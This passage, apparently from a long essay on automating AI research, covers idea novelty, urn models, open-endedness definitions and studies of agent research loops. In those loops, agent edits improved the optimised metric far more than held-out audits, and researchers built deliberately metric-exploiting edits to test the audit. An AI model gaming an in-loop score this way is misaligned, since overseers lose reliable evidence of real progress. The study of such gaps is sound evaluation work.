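|---|---|---|---|---|
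| Established | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.79 | 2.63 |
| New | 3.10 | 2.91 | 2.76 | 2.53 |

In the small experiment, the established method could match the new one with 15% as much computation, so a researcher would probably discard the new method. At 10,000 times the scale, the established method would need about 37 times as much computation to match the new one. The score is accurate at every scale, but choosing by the small experiment's score would make the researcher reject the method that is better at large scale.

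The trap is less severe than the hard maze because a second measurement can reveal it. Between 1× and 10×, the new method's loss falls by 0.19 and the established method's by 0.11. Measuring both sizes takes 11 times as much compute as measuring the small one, but far less than a full-scale run. Random variation may hide the difference in slopes, however. People have also usually spent years tuning the established method, while nobody has optimised the new one's initial settings.

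Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse at small scale and better at large scale, but they don't identify one. Their Transformers already beat LSTMs in the small experiments, though by less than at large scale. There seems to be better evidence for methods that help at small scale and hurt at large scale. Forethought cites research which found that filtering, the removal of low-quality text from training data, helps with a small budget but does harm with a large enough one. Researchers who tested only small models would keep filtering and learn too late that it had stopped helping.

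Even a scaling law can mislead if it comes from small experiments. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger models. With ten times the computation, they would make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only about 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model size and data should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models Kaplan's team had used. At the scales that team tested, the two recommendations are similarly efficient, so the error substantially reduced efficiency only in larger runs.

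Forethought argues that growing compute budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM at that year's computing power. Its discoverer would need less judgment than Vaswani's team did, because poor tuning couldn't hide such a large advantage. This kind of deception should therefore fade as long as budgets keep growing. If they stop growing, methods that are better only at a larger scale will stay hidden.

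### Which parts are a climb and which are a maze

Much everyday research seems to advance through small, steady improvements. Researchers can test faster code, new settings and modified components in short runs, and an improvement usually shows up straight away. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a later post by Gundlach, finds that the speedrun's gains were similar on a model with 350 million weights and that none of its changes clearly depended strongly on scale. However, Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, warned that some of them probably wouldn't work on larger models. Selecting training data may also advance incrementally. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many past data improvements by experiment, although the filtering result is a reason to repeat such tests at several sizes. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*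 gave AI agents this kind of incremental work in 153 runs.

New architectures for very large models are harder to judge, since a small test may underestimate their performance or even rank them in the wrong order. A well-funded laboratory can usually overcome this problem by testing at several sizes. The hardest ideas to reach are those that need hardware nobody has built. No affordable experiment gives them a good score, and improving existing methods makes chip makers less likely to build that hardware.

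The Transformer doesn't fit fully into either group. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it contributed far more than all the small refinements together. But it also scored well from the beginning, so a laboratory that cared only about predicting text could have recognised its value in a modest experiment in 2017. Somebody still had to propose it first, and the people who did were trying to improve translation.

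## Measures and models of lasting novelty

An automated search needs a supply of new proposals as well as a good way to test them, because scoring can only select among ideas that have already been proposed. The simplest way to measure that supply is to count how many proposals are new, but such counts can mislead, because a search that will soon run out of new ideas can produce more of them at first than a search that never runs out.

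### Drawing from a closed pool

Suppose a search draws at random from a fixed pool of N equally likely ideas. One draw misses a given idea with probability 1 − 1/N. The chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/N) for a large pool. After n draws, the number of different ideas found is therefore about

N × (1 − e^(−n/N))

For a pool of 200 ideas, this gives the following results.

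| Draws | Different ideas found | Chance that the next idea is new |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 61% |
| 200 | 126 | 37% |
| 400 | 173 | 14% |
| 800 | 196 | 2% |

The first 400 draws find 173 ideas, and the next 400 find only about 23 more.

A laboratory doesn't know the size of the pool, but it can estimate it from repeats. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

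chance that the next idea is new ≈ ideas seen exactly once ÷ number of draws

This is because a draw would have been new if it had come last only if no other draw produced the same idea. In 400 draws from the pool of 200, about 54 ideas appear exactly once, and 54/400 is 13.5%. This matches the share of the pool that the search hasn't seen, 27 ideas out of 200. If all ideas are equally likely, the search has covered 86.5% of the pool, and dividing the 173 ideas found by 0.865 gives back 200.

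Real proposers favour some ideas over others. In the earlier example with 1,000 ideas, where nine in ten proposals were for the same ten ideas, 1,000 proposals produced about 105 different ones. Someone who fitted the closed-pool formula to that result would conclude that the pool held about 105 ideas and none were left, when 895 were. The Good–Turing estimate does better because it doesn't assume equal chances. About 90 ideas would have appeared exactly once, which gives a 9% chance that the next proposal is new. But the estimate doesn't measure how many ideas remain. An idea the proposer would produce once in a billion tries barely affects it, even if that idea is as important as the Transformer.

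### Four thousand research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) made a count of this kind. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in prompting research, the study of how to instruct language models. Each prompt included ten randomly chosen relevant papers, the titles of all earlier ideas, and an instruction not to repeat those ideas.

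A small neural network then converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Si and colleagues compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the running total of different ideas eventually levelled off. Si and colleagues don't say how many ideas appeared only once, but it can't be more than about 200, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next idea is new can't exceed about 5%. If 40 ideas had appeared once, the estimate would be 1%, and another 1,000 proposals would add at most about ten new ideas. These figures are rough because the estimate assumes independent draws, whereas the prompts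 changed as the list of earlier titles grew.

Poor coverage explains the plateau at 200 ideas per topic at least as well as a real limit on the number of ideas does, because all the proposals came from one model and one kind of prompt. The count also depends on the similarity threshold, which Si and colleagues chose after inspecting pairs of ideas by hand. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, a 2026 paper, treats anything above 0.5 as similar. Applying that threshold to the same lists of numbers would leave fewer distinct ideas. Researchers must also choose a threshold when they cluster an agent's code edits by meaning.

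No single idea showed the repetition. Experts who didn't know the ideas' origin rated the agent's best proposals as more novel than human researchers' ideas, by 0.94 points on a ten-point scale with each reviewer weighted equally. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, because 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

### Newer models

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested newer models but compared kinds of idea instead of counting duplicates. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted all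 the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate literatures or methods | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across kinds of motivation | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |

The last row is normalised entropy, which is 0 if every idea is of one kind and 1 if all seven kinds are equally common:

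−(1/log₂ 7) × [p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₇ log₂ p₇]

Here p₁ to p₇ are the shares of the seven kinds. A source with 60% of its ideas in one kind and the rest spread evenly over the other six would score 0.71.

More reasoning made the ideas less varied. When Chen and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 50% to 71%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only other model they tested this way, the share rose from 52% to 59%. Giving the models summaries of the full papers didn't bring either one closer to the human mix. Given the same earlier papers, the two models also produced ideas more similar to each other than to the human idea, so a laboratory that used both would gain less variety than it might expect.

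The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Their prompt asked for gaps across several papers, which invites ideas about connecting them, although Chen and colleagues report that other wordings gave similar results. The human ideas had also passed their authors' own scrutiny and peer review, while the study counted each model's first answer. The seven kinds are also broad, and a model could have thousands of different ideas for connecting things. The results are therefore evidence that the models cover the kinds poorly, but not that they are running out of new ideas.

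Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked models for ideas for new products that college students could buy for under $50. Newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, but less varied ideas than people did. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, their coverage of the range of possible products kept growing and came close to human coverage. Some parts of that range that people had explored were still hard for the models to reach.

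A curve that hasn't levelled off after 1,000 ideas may still come from a finite pool. If the pool held 5,000 equally likely ideas, 1,000 draws would yield about 906 different ones, and the curve would look almost straight. Terwiesch and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that such pools contain thousands of unique ideas. They also brought variety close to the human level by combining models from different companies, or by giving a model randomly chosen personas and design constraints. So at least for products, some of the narrowness comes from how people use the models.

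### A pool that grows

A closed pool leaves out the possibility that one discovery opens the way to others, as momentum did for Adam. The biologist Stuart Kauffman described this as an expansion of the adjacent possible, the set of things one step away from what already exists. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, modelled it with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour could stand for an idea. The model repeats three steps:

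1. Draw a ball at random and note its colour.
2. Put it back, along with ρ more balls of the same colour.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

The second step makes familiar ideas more likely to come up again, and the third enlarges the adjacent possible.

Suppose the urn starts with one red, one blue and one green ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1. Drawing red adds two red balls and one ball each of two new colours, say yellow and purple. The urn now holds three red balls and four balls of colours that haven't been drawn, so the chance that the next colour is new is 4/7. Drawing red again adds only two more red balls, so the chance falls to 4/9. Drawing blue instead would make the chance 5/11.

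If N₀ is the number of balls at the start and D is the number of different colours drawn after t draws, D grows at the rate

dD/dt = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt)

The numerator is the number of balls whose colour hasn't been drawn yet, and the denominator is the total number of balls. The long-run behaviour depends on which of ν and ρ is larger.

If ν is smaller than ρ, the copies in the term ρt eventually outnumber everything else. The rate is then close to (ν/ρ) × D/t, so D grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ), and new colours keep appearing but become rarer. With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, the exponent is ½, so 100 times as many draws yield ten times as many colours.

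If ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to t. Putting D = ct into the equation and ignoring N₀ gives c = (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1). With ν = 2 and ρ = 1, c is ⅓, so about a third of all draws produce a new colour, however long the process runs.

The table compares both cases with a closed pool of 10,000 equally likely ideas. The urns start with three balls. The figures are approximate because individual runs vary.

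| Draws | Closed pool of 10,000 | Urn with ν = 1, ρ = 2 | Urn with ν = 2, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 952 | 44 | 362 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 140 | 3,430 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 446 | 33,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,413 | 334,000 |

After 1,000 draws, the closed pool looks like the best source of new ideas, though it is the only one of the three that will run out. The urn with ν = 1 never runs out, but it needs about 50 million draws to overtake the closed pool, so a laboratory with a limited budget might well prefer the closed pool.

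If ν is zero, each new colour drawn adds one unseen colour to replace it, so the number of unseen colours stays the same while copies of seen colours accumulate, and D grows only logarithmically with t. In this model, lasting novelty at a useful rate requires each discovery to open more than one new possibility on average.

Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of human activity. They counted a novelty each time an item first appeared, such as a word new to a text or a song new to a listener. In every dataset, the number of different items grew as a power of the total number of events, with exponents from 0.45 for words in books to 0.78 for tags on a bookmarking website. With these exponents, ten times as much activity yields about three to six times as many different items. Many of these novelties were new only to one person, so they are a loose analogy for discoveries.

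The shape of such a curve doesn't prove that the pool was growing. As Tria and colleagues acknowledge, random draws from a fixed set of items can produce the same curve if the items' frequencies follow a suitable power law, though they consider the assumption of random draws strong and sometimes unrealistic. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) tested a related urn model in which every colour is present from the start, and the model did not reproduce the observed pattern. Timing provides better evidence that one novelty leads to another. On the music website Last.fm, songs by the same writer clustered much more than they did in a randomly shuffled version of the data.

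Sticking to familiar topics can slow discovery even when the pool grows quickly. In a second version of the urn, colours belong to topics, and colours unrelated to the previous draw are less likely to be drawn. With ν = 10 and ρ = 8, new colours appear at a constant rate in the simple urn. When Tria and colleagues gave unrelated colours 0.3 times the normal weight, the number of distinct colours drawn grew only as t^0.375.

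Nobody seems to have measured ν or ρ for machine learning research. A growth curve with an exponent below one would give only their ratio, and plotting one would first require deciding what counts as one idea. The urn model also assumes that ν stays constant, so that the thousandth discovery opens as many possibilities as the first. We can use the model to derive the consequences of that assumption, but not to show that it holds for research.

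### New ideas and useful ideas

The urn model counts every colour equally, whether it represents the Transformer or an untried learning rate. But more novel ideas are not always more valuable. Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers which products they would buy. Ideas from GPT-4 were seven times as likely as human ideas to rank in the top tenth, although customers found them slightly less novel and they were much less varied as a set.

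Research papers can also score low on novelty. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how often work on automated research repeats earlier work. Human papers from 2026 reused an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than proposals by agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. A measure based only on distance from earlier work would therefore score the agents' proposals higher. But a familiar method may make a new experiment more likely to work, and the published papers reported finished research, while the proposals did not.

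A laboratory could apply the Good–Turing estimate to useful ideas alone. If 54 of 400 proposals appeared exactly once, and four of those 54 proved useful, the chance that the next proposal is both new and useful would be about 1%. An estimate based on only four successes is very uncertain, and the laboratory would have to test all 54 proposals to find them. Wang and colleagues could apply such a standard automatically in ANNECS, their count of obstacle courses, because a simulator showed whether a walker had learned the course.

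### Two definitions of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

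- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Their everyday example is a student who reads the papers of another laboratory. With invented errors, the student's predictions might look like this.

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 30 | Error on paper 40 | Error on paper 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
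| 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Errors increase along each row, because later papers are more surprising to a student who stopped reading early. They decrease down each column, because the student has read more papers. The laboratory is open-ended for this student as long as both patterns continue.

A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer has learned that every frame is static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A closed pool of 200 ideas fails in the same way when the observer knows the whole pool. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels remains surprising, but it fails the learnability condition because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

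A real system can be open-ended for a limited time, which Hughes and colleagues call finitely open-ended. They discuss AdA, an agent that learned a huge range of tasks in a simulated world and whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, though they allow that retraining or outside checks on its output could change this.

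A system can satisfy the definition and still miss large areas of its domain. The Go program AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended. Yet other researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to use that beat reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero. The definition also leaves the observer to judge value by deciding which features are worth predicting. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system working on all of mathematics or all proteins might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

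In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026), Zhu and Van Roy object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their definition therefore starts with a reward. It applies to bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward, without knowing beforehand which actions tend to give high rewards.

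The bit-equivalent of a level of expected reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that achieves it. Under one definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent over a run grows in proportion to the run's length.

A choice among 200 research ideas with fixed payoffs fails this test. Specifying the best idea takes at most log₂ 200 bits (about 7.6), so eventually more information cannot improve the choice. Even an infinite list of actions fails if their payoffs are independent and follow the same distribution, because the average bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of tries.

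Zhu and Van Roy's example of an environment that passes is like an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. Only about 16% of switches have a positive value, so an agent that has learned none of the values should leave every switch off and earn zero. An agent that has learned the values of m switches can turn on the positive ones and earn about 0.083 × m on average. It must learn roughly 120 values to average a reward of 10 and roughly 240 to average 20, and there are always more to learn.

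An agent that considers only a fixed set of switches eventually stops improving. Thompson sampling, a standard method that guesses all the values from past results and acts on the guess, turns on far too many unknown switches if it considers the whole row. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can succeed by gradually increasing the number of switches it considers, but a person has to supply the schedule. A bandit also can't represent how a discovery in machine learning changes which actions are available, because the agent's choices in a bandit never change them.

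The definition measures how much information an agent needs to improve, not how much that improvement is worth. In another version of the environment, the reward is either 0 or 1, and the sum of the switches affects only the chance of getting 1. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this version is open-ended too. Raising the sum from 5 to 10 increases that chance from 99.3% to 99.995%, so an agent could keep learning forever while its gains shrank towards zero.

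## Narrowing in research loops driven by a metric

Si and colleagues' model repeated itself when it listed research ideas, but it never tested them. In a research loop, an AI agent does test its ideas by editing code, running it and keeping the edits that improve a score. In the first controlled study of long research loops, the agent still settled on a few kinds of edit, even though scores from real experiments could have steered it away from ideas that had stopped working. Much of the improvement it measured did not carry over to other tests.

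### The simplest research loop

Karpathy's autoresearch, which he released in 2026, is a script of about 630 lines that lets a language model improve the training of a much smaller one on a single GPU. As He, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Beneath the Diff* (2026), the agent may edit only one file, which contains the training code. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent reads the current code and a summary of earlier attempts, and proposes a change.
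2. The changed code trains the small model for five minutes.
3. The program measures the small model's loss on text kept back from training.
4. If the loss has fallen by more than random variation would explain, the change stays. Otherwise the program restores the previous version.

At five minutes per run, the loop tests nearly 300 changes a day. The loss in step 3 is the in-loop metric, the score the loop optimises. A held-out metric is a score on data or tasks that the agent doesn't see.

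The loop keeps only one version of the code, so in the earlier example it would undo the switch to momentum unless the agent lowered the learning rate in the same edit.

### Many edits of a few kinds

He and colleagues ran this loop on four tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the edits.

| Task | Model being improved | In-loop metric | Held-out tests used as an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | GPT-2 design, 124 million weights | Loss on similar web text | Predicting text from two other collections |
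| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | How often a judge prefers its answers to reference answers | General knowledge, following precise instructions |
| Reasoning | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | School maths problems | Science questions, harder maths |
| Prompt writing | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights, left unchanged | Easy science questions | Harder science and common-sense questions |

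He and colleagues measured the variety of the edits in two ways. The first compared the text of the 20 most recent accepted edits by counting the character changes needed to turn one edit into another, for each pair. The second compared the edits' purposes. The agent described each edit's purpose in one sentence, a neural network converted the sentence into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped descriptions with similar numbers. They then counted the clusters that had recently gained a member. An edit that lengthens the learning rate's warm-up and one that slows its later decline may share no text, but they would probably fall in the same cluster because both adjust the learning-rate schedule.

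Over 500 iterations, the variety of the text barely changed on all four tasks, while the number of clusters fell by 50% to 70%. Someone monitoring only the code would not have noticed that the agent kept trying the same few things.

In the pretraining logs, the agent changed the optimiser, the architecture and the data during the first 50 or so iterations. By iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the settings of the AdamW optimiser. In one run, the agent lengthened the warm-up from 200 steps to 240 at iteration 257, then shortened it to 220 at iteration 289. It also raised an AdamW setting from 0.95 to 0.97 near the start and later lowered it to 0.96. The loop accepted all of these edits because each appeared to lower the loss, but some of the apparent gains were probably due to chance.

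Counting clusters requires several choices, so He and colleagues repeated the count for instruction tuning with other language models, other ways of turning sentences into numbers and other clustering settings. The count fell by between 62% and 71% each time. For pretraining, 71% of late edits touched the optimiser or the schedule, according to a program that examined the code directly, without a language model.

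They also sorted the edits into nine fixed categories and calculated the entropy, this time without normalising it. For instruction tuning, it fell from 1.76 to 1.18 between iterations 30 and 300, which is like going from 5.8 equally common kinds of edit to 3.3. The pattern was similar on the same task with GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 as the proposers, and with a different coding agent, Aider.

### Gains that did not carry over

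This narrowing would do no harm if the agent had settled on the most useful kinds of edit. To check whether it had, He and colleagues tested the improved models on the audit tasks. By iteration 300, the average in-loop gain was 2.0 to 2.6 times the average audit gain. They define the faithfulness ratio as the audit gain divided by the in-loop gain, so it is 1 if the whole improvement carries over.

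The pretraining results illustrate why the ratio matters. Gains are reductions in loss, and the last column multiplies the two before it.

| Method | In-loop gain | Faithfulness ratio | Gain on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.142 | 0.41 | 0.058 |
| Random edits | 0.073 | 0.78 | 0.057 |
| Diversity-aware loop | 0.139 | 0.78 | 0.108 |

The plain loop did almost twice as well as random edits on the in-loop metric, but the two did equally well on the audit. The program drew the random edits from 200 changes that the model had proposed in the first iteration, without calling the model again. On this task, adjusting to the results of 300 experiments therefore gave the agent no more audited improvement than picking at random from its own first suggestions.

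On the other three tasks, the same multiplication puts the plain loop slightly ahead, with 4.1 percentage points against 3.3 for instruction tuning, 4.4 against 4.1 for reasoning and 4.6 against 4.0 for prompt writing. These leads are small compared with the variation between runs. The diversity-aware loop gained 7.0 to 8.5 points on these tasks.

A ratio below 1 could simply mean that the audit measured a different ability. He and colleagues checked this with edits whose value they already knew. Twelve improvements from published recipes, including some from the NanoGPT speedrun, had an average ratio of 0.93. Eight edits they designed to exploit the in-loop metric, for instance by ordering the training examples to suit the particular validation text, averaged 0.11. The audit can distinguish real improvements from fake ones, at least when edits are made one at a time.

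A longer run gave no sign that the loop would correct itself, though it was only a single run. After 1,000 iterations of instruction tuning, the entropy had fallen to 0.94, equivalent to about 2.6 equally common kinds of edit, and the faithfulness ratio had dropped from 0.46 to 0.31. The ratio would fall by the same amount if the in-loop gain grew by half while the audited gain stayed the same, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse on the audit.

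The study is a preprint. Its main experiments had three to five runs per setting, and each run used one GPU. The models had at most 3 billion weights, except in one additional run with 8 billion, which gave similar results. Training for only five minutes may itself favour small adjustments over changes that help at a larger scale.

### What the remedy changes

The diversity-aware loop, which He and colleagues call DAPS, adds three parts to the plain one.

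The first part favours rare kinds of edit. The agent makes eight proposals at a time, and the program weights each by 1/p, where p is the share of the last 20 accepted edits that were of the same kind. Suppose 12 of those 20 changed the schedule and one changed the data. A schedule edit then gets a weight of 1.67 and a data edit gets 20. If seven of the eight proposals change the schedule and one changes the data, the data edit has a 63% chance of being selected, compared with 12.5% if all eight were equally likely.

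The second part is a memory of the last 200 accepted edits. It rejects any proposal whose description is too similar to one of them, so the loop doesn't spend five minutes of training on a near-duplicate.

The third part is a gate that compares the in-loop gain with the audited gain every ten iterations. If the in-loop gain exceeds the audited gain by too much, the gate restores the last version with an acceptable gap and notifies the agent that the recent edits failed. On average, it did this fewer than three times per 300-iteration run.

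The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Version | In-loop gain, relative to plain loop | Faithfulness ratio | Fall in number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 1.00 | 0.44 | 68% |
| Favouring rare kinds | 0.99 | 0.58 | 46% |
| Memory | 0.98 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Gate | 0.95 | 0.67 | 55% |
| Favouring rare kinds and memory | 0.99 | 0.71 | 28% |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.79 | 21% |

The gate improved faithfulness the most, but it has an advantage on this measure because it reads the audit. He and colleagues therefore kept another set of tests that no part of the loop used. On those tests, the full version had a ratio of 0.74, compared with 0.41 for the plain loop. The version with only the first two parts, which never had access to outside tests, reached 0.67.

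That last figure also helps distinguish poor coverage from a lack of useful edits. With the same agent, task and number of experiments, a wider choice of edits gave more improvement that carried over, so the plain loop still had useful edits left to find when it narrowed.

People often suggest raising a language model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often, to get more varied output. He and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.2. The faithfulness ratio for pretraining rose only from 0.41 to 0.43, and across the four tasks the number of clusters still fell by 61%. They attribute this to temperature mostly changing the details within a kind of edit. The agent might choose a warm-up of 230 steps instead of 240, but it would still be adjusting the warm-up.

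### The model's habits and the loop's selection

He and colleagues propose two sources of the narrowing and a process that amplifies it. A language model's training data presumably contains far more about tuning learning rates than about writing unusual loss functions, so the model proposes the former more often. Selection also favors small adjustments, because they improve the score reliably while bold changes often make it worse. The history of accepted edits then amplifies the narrowing, because the agent reads those edits before making its next proposal and tends to imitate them.

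Suppose 60% of an agent's proposals tune a setting and 40% change the network's structure. The loop accepts 30% of the tuning edits and 10% of the structural ones. Tuning then makes up 82% of accepted edits. If the agent's next proposals have this same mix, tuning makes up 93% of the next accepted edits.

The same thing happens even if structural proposals gain more on average. If an accepted structural edit gains five units and an accepted tuning edit gains one, a structural proposal gains 0.5 units on average and a tuning proposal 0.3. The agent still makes fewer and fewer structural proposals, because the mix depends on how often edits succeed, not on how much they gain.

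Habit alone can't explain the narrowing in the pretraining runs, since the same model proposed a broad mix of edits at the start. Something that changed during the run must have contributed. But narrowing can also happen without selection by a score, as Si and colleagues' list of duplicates showed. Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar effect with an agent that repeatedly revised its product ideas to make them bolder. Its ideas scored 0.575 for diversity (one minus their average similarity), while ideas from an agent whose problem was picked by a person scored 0.739. The first agent had no experimental feedback on which ideas worked, so revising its own output may have been enough to narrow them.

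The random edits were scored by the same in-loop metric as the agent's edits, but nobody adapted the proposals to the results, and their faithfulness ratios stayed between 0.74 and 0.81. This suggests that selection does most damage when it also shapes what the agent proposes next. However, the random edits achieved only about half the in-loop gain, and the plain loop's early gains carried over better than its later ones, so part of the difference may come from how far each search had progressed.

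The memory preserved more clusters than favouring rare kinds of edit did. The account predicted the opposite, because it treats the agent's preference for certain kinds of edit as the root of the problem. The memory may have preserved more because it removes descriptions with similar numbers, and the clusters consist of such descriptions. Hiding the history from the agent, or accepting edits at random, would better separate the causes.

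The remedy for narrowing depends on its cause. If the cause is selection and the loop's own history, one remedy is to restart from an older version with an agent that hasn't seen the recent edits. Restarting won't fix narrowing caused by the model's tendencies, because a new agent using the same model will share them.

### Whether more agents help

Combining different models could offset one model's tendencies if the others have different ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) doubt that models differ enough. They gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, collected 50 answers per model to each, and measured the cosine similarity between answers. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same company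 produced an identical motto. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity if their training is similar. They mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes of the similarity, but leave the question open.

These similarity figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs respond to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but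 nobody collected human answers for comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The models shared a strong preference but could give other answers, and changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

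Findings about metaphors may not apply to experiments, and the earlier evidence on ideas was mixed. Combining models helped with product ideas, but two models' research ideas were more similar to each other than to the human idea.

Letting agents exchange ideas has also had mixed results. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) reports that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas each made research ideas more diverse. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites work in which the way agents interacted made them converge too early. A survey, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), notes that adding agents doesn't always help and that three rounds of critique and revision are often enough. Part of the difficulty is that proposals from such a group share a history and so aren't independent samples, as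 *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out. Agents that read each other's work may therefore explore less than the same number working separately.

SwarmResearch limits how much its agents share by using separate branches and blank conversations. In Virk and colleagues' test on speeding up a language model, several agents had already worked on a series of related ideas when the 23rd agent started from the original program and tried processing several texts at once. This change contributed the most speed to the best solution. SwarmResearch's agents typically rewrote about three times as many lines per attempt as those in CORAL, where agents share a memory.

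The speedup reduced accuracy on the test questions from 65.8% to 60.6%, mostly because more answers ran over the length limit. Autoresearch's much smaller speedup left accuracy unchanged.

The coordinating agent also narrowed the search by default. It first launched agents on several approaches, then moved more and more of them onto the best one and told them which ideas to try. Virk and colleagues had to instruct it not to. They report that the approaches still tended to be variations on known ones, and that the attempts that seemed new to the researchers performed poorly. Separate branches can therefore preserve unusual ideas that an agent has already had, but they don't make the model more inventive.

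### When variety improves results

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 attempts by agents at 75 machine learning competitions. Agents with more varied plans tended to win more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. The study measured variety by the types of model that an agent planned to train in its first five ideas.

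Better language models could account for much of this, since the stronger ones in the study also proposed more varied plans. In *FML-bench* (2025), agents that explored more widely tended to do better when the language model was the same, but variety wasn't decisive when the agent's program stayed fixed and only the language model changed.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on 22 of the competitions. They removed the instructions that encouraged variety and told the agents to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

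About half of this drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. The agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to fall back on. So variety helped partly by protecting against plans that the agent couldn't carry out, and that benefit should shrink as agents get better at programming. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter more for exploring possible solutions, but their experiment doesn't test this.

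The agent program that runs a language model also affects how varied the plans are. When one program used OpenAI's o3, boosted decision trees and convolutional networks accounted for 70% of its initial plans. When another program used o3, the four most common model types together accounted for 68%. Some of a language model's apparent preference for certain model types therefore comes from the instructions it is given.

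### Ten alignment failures

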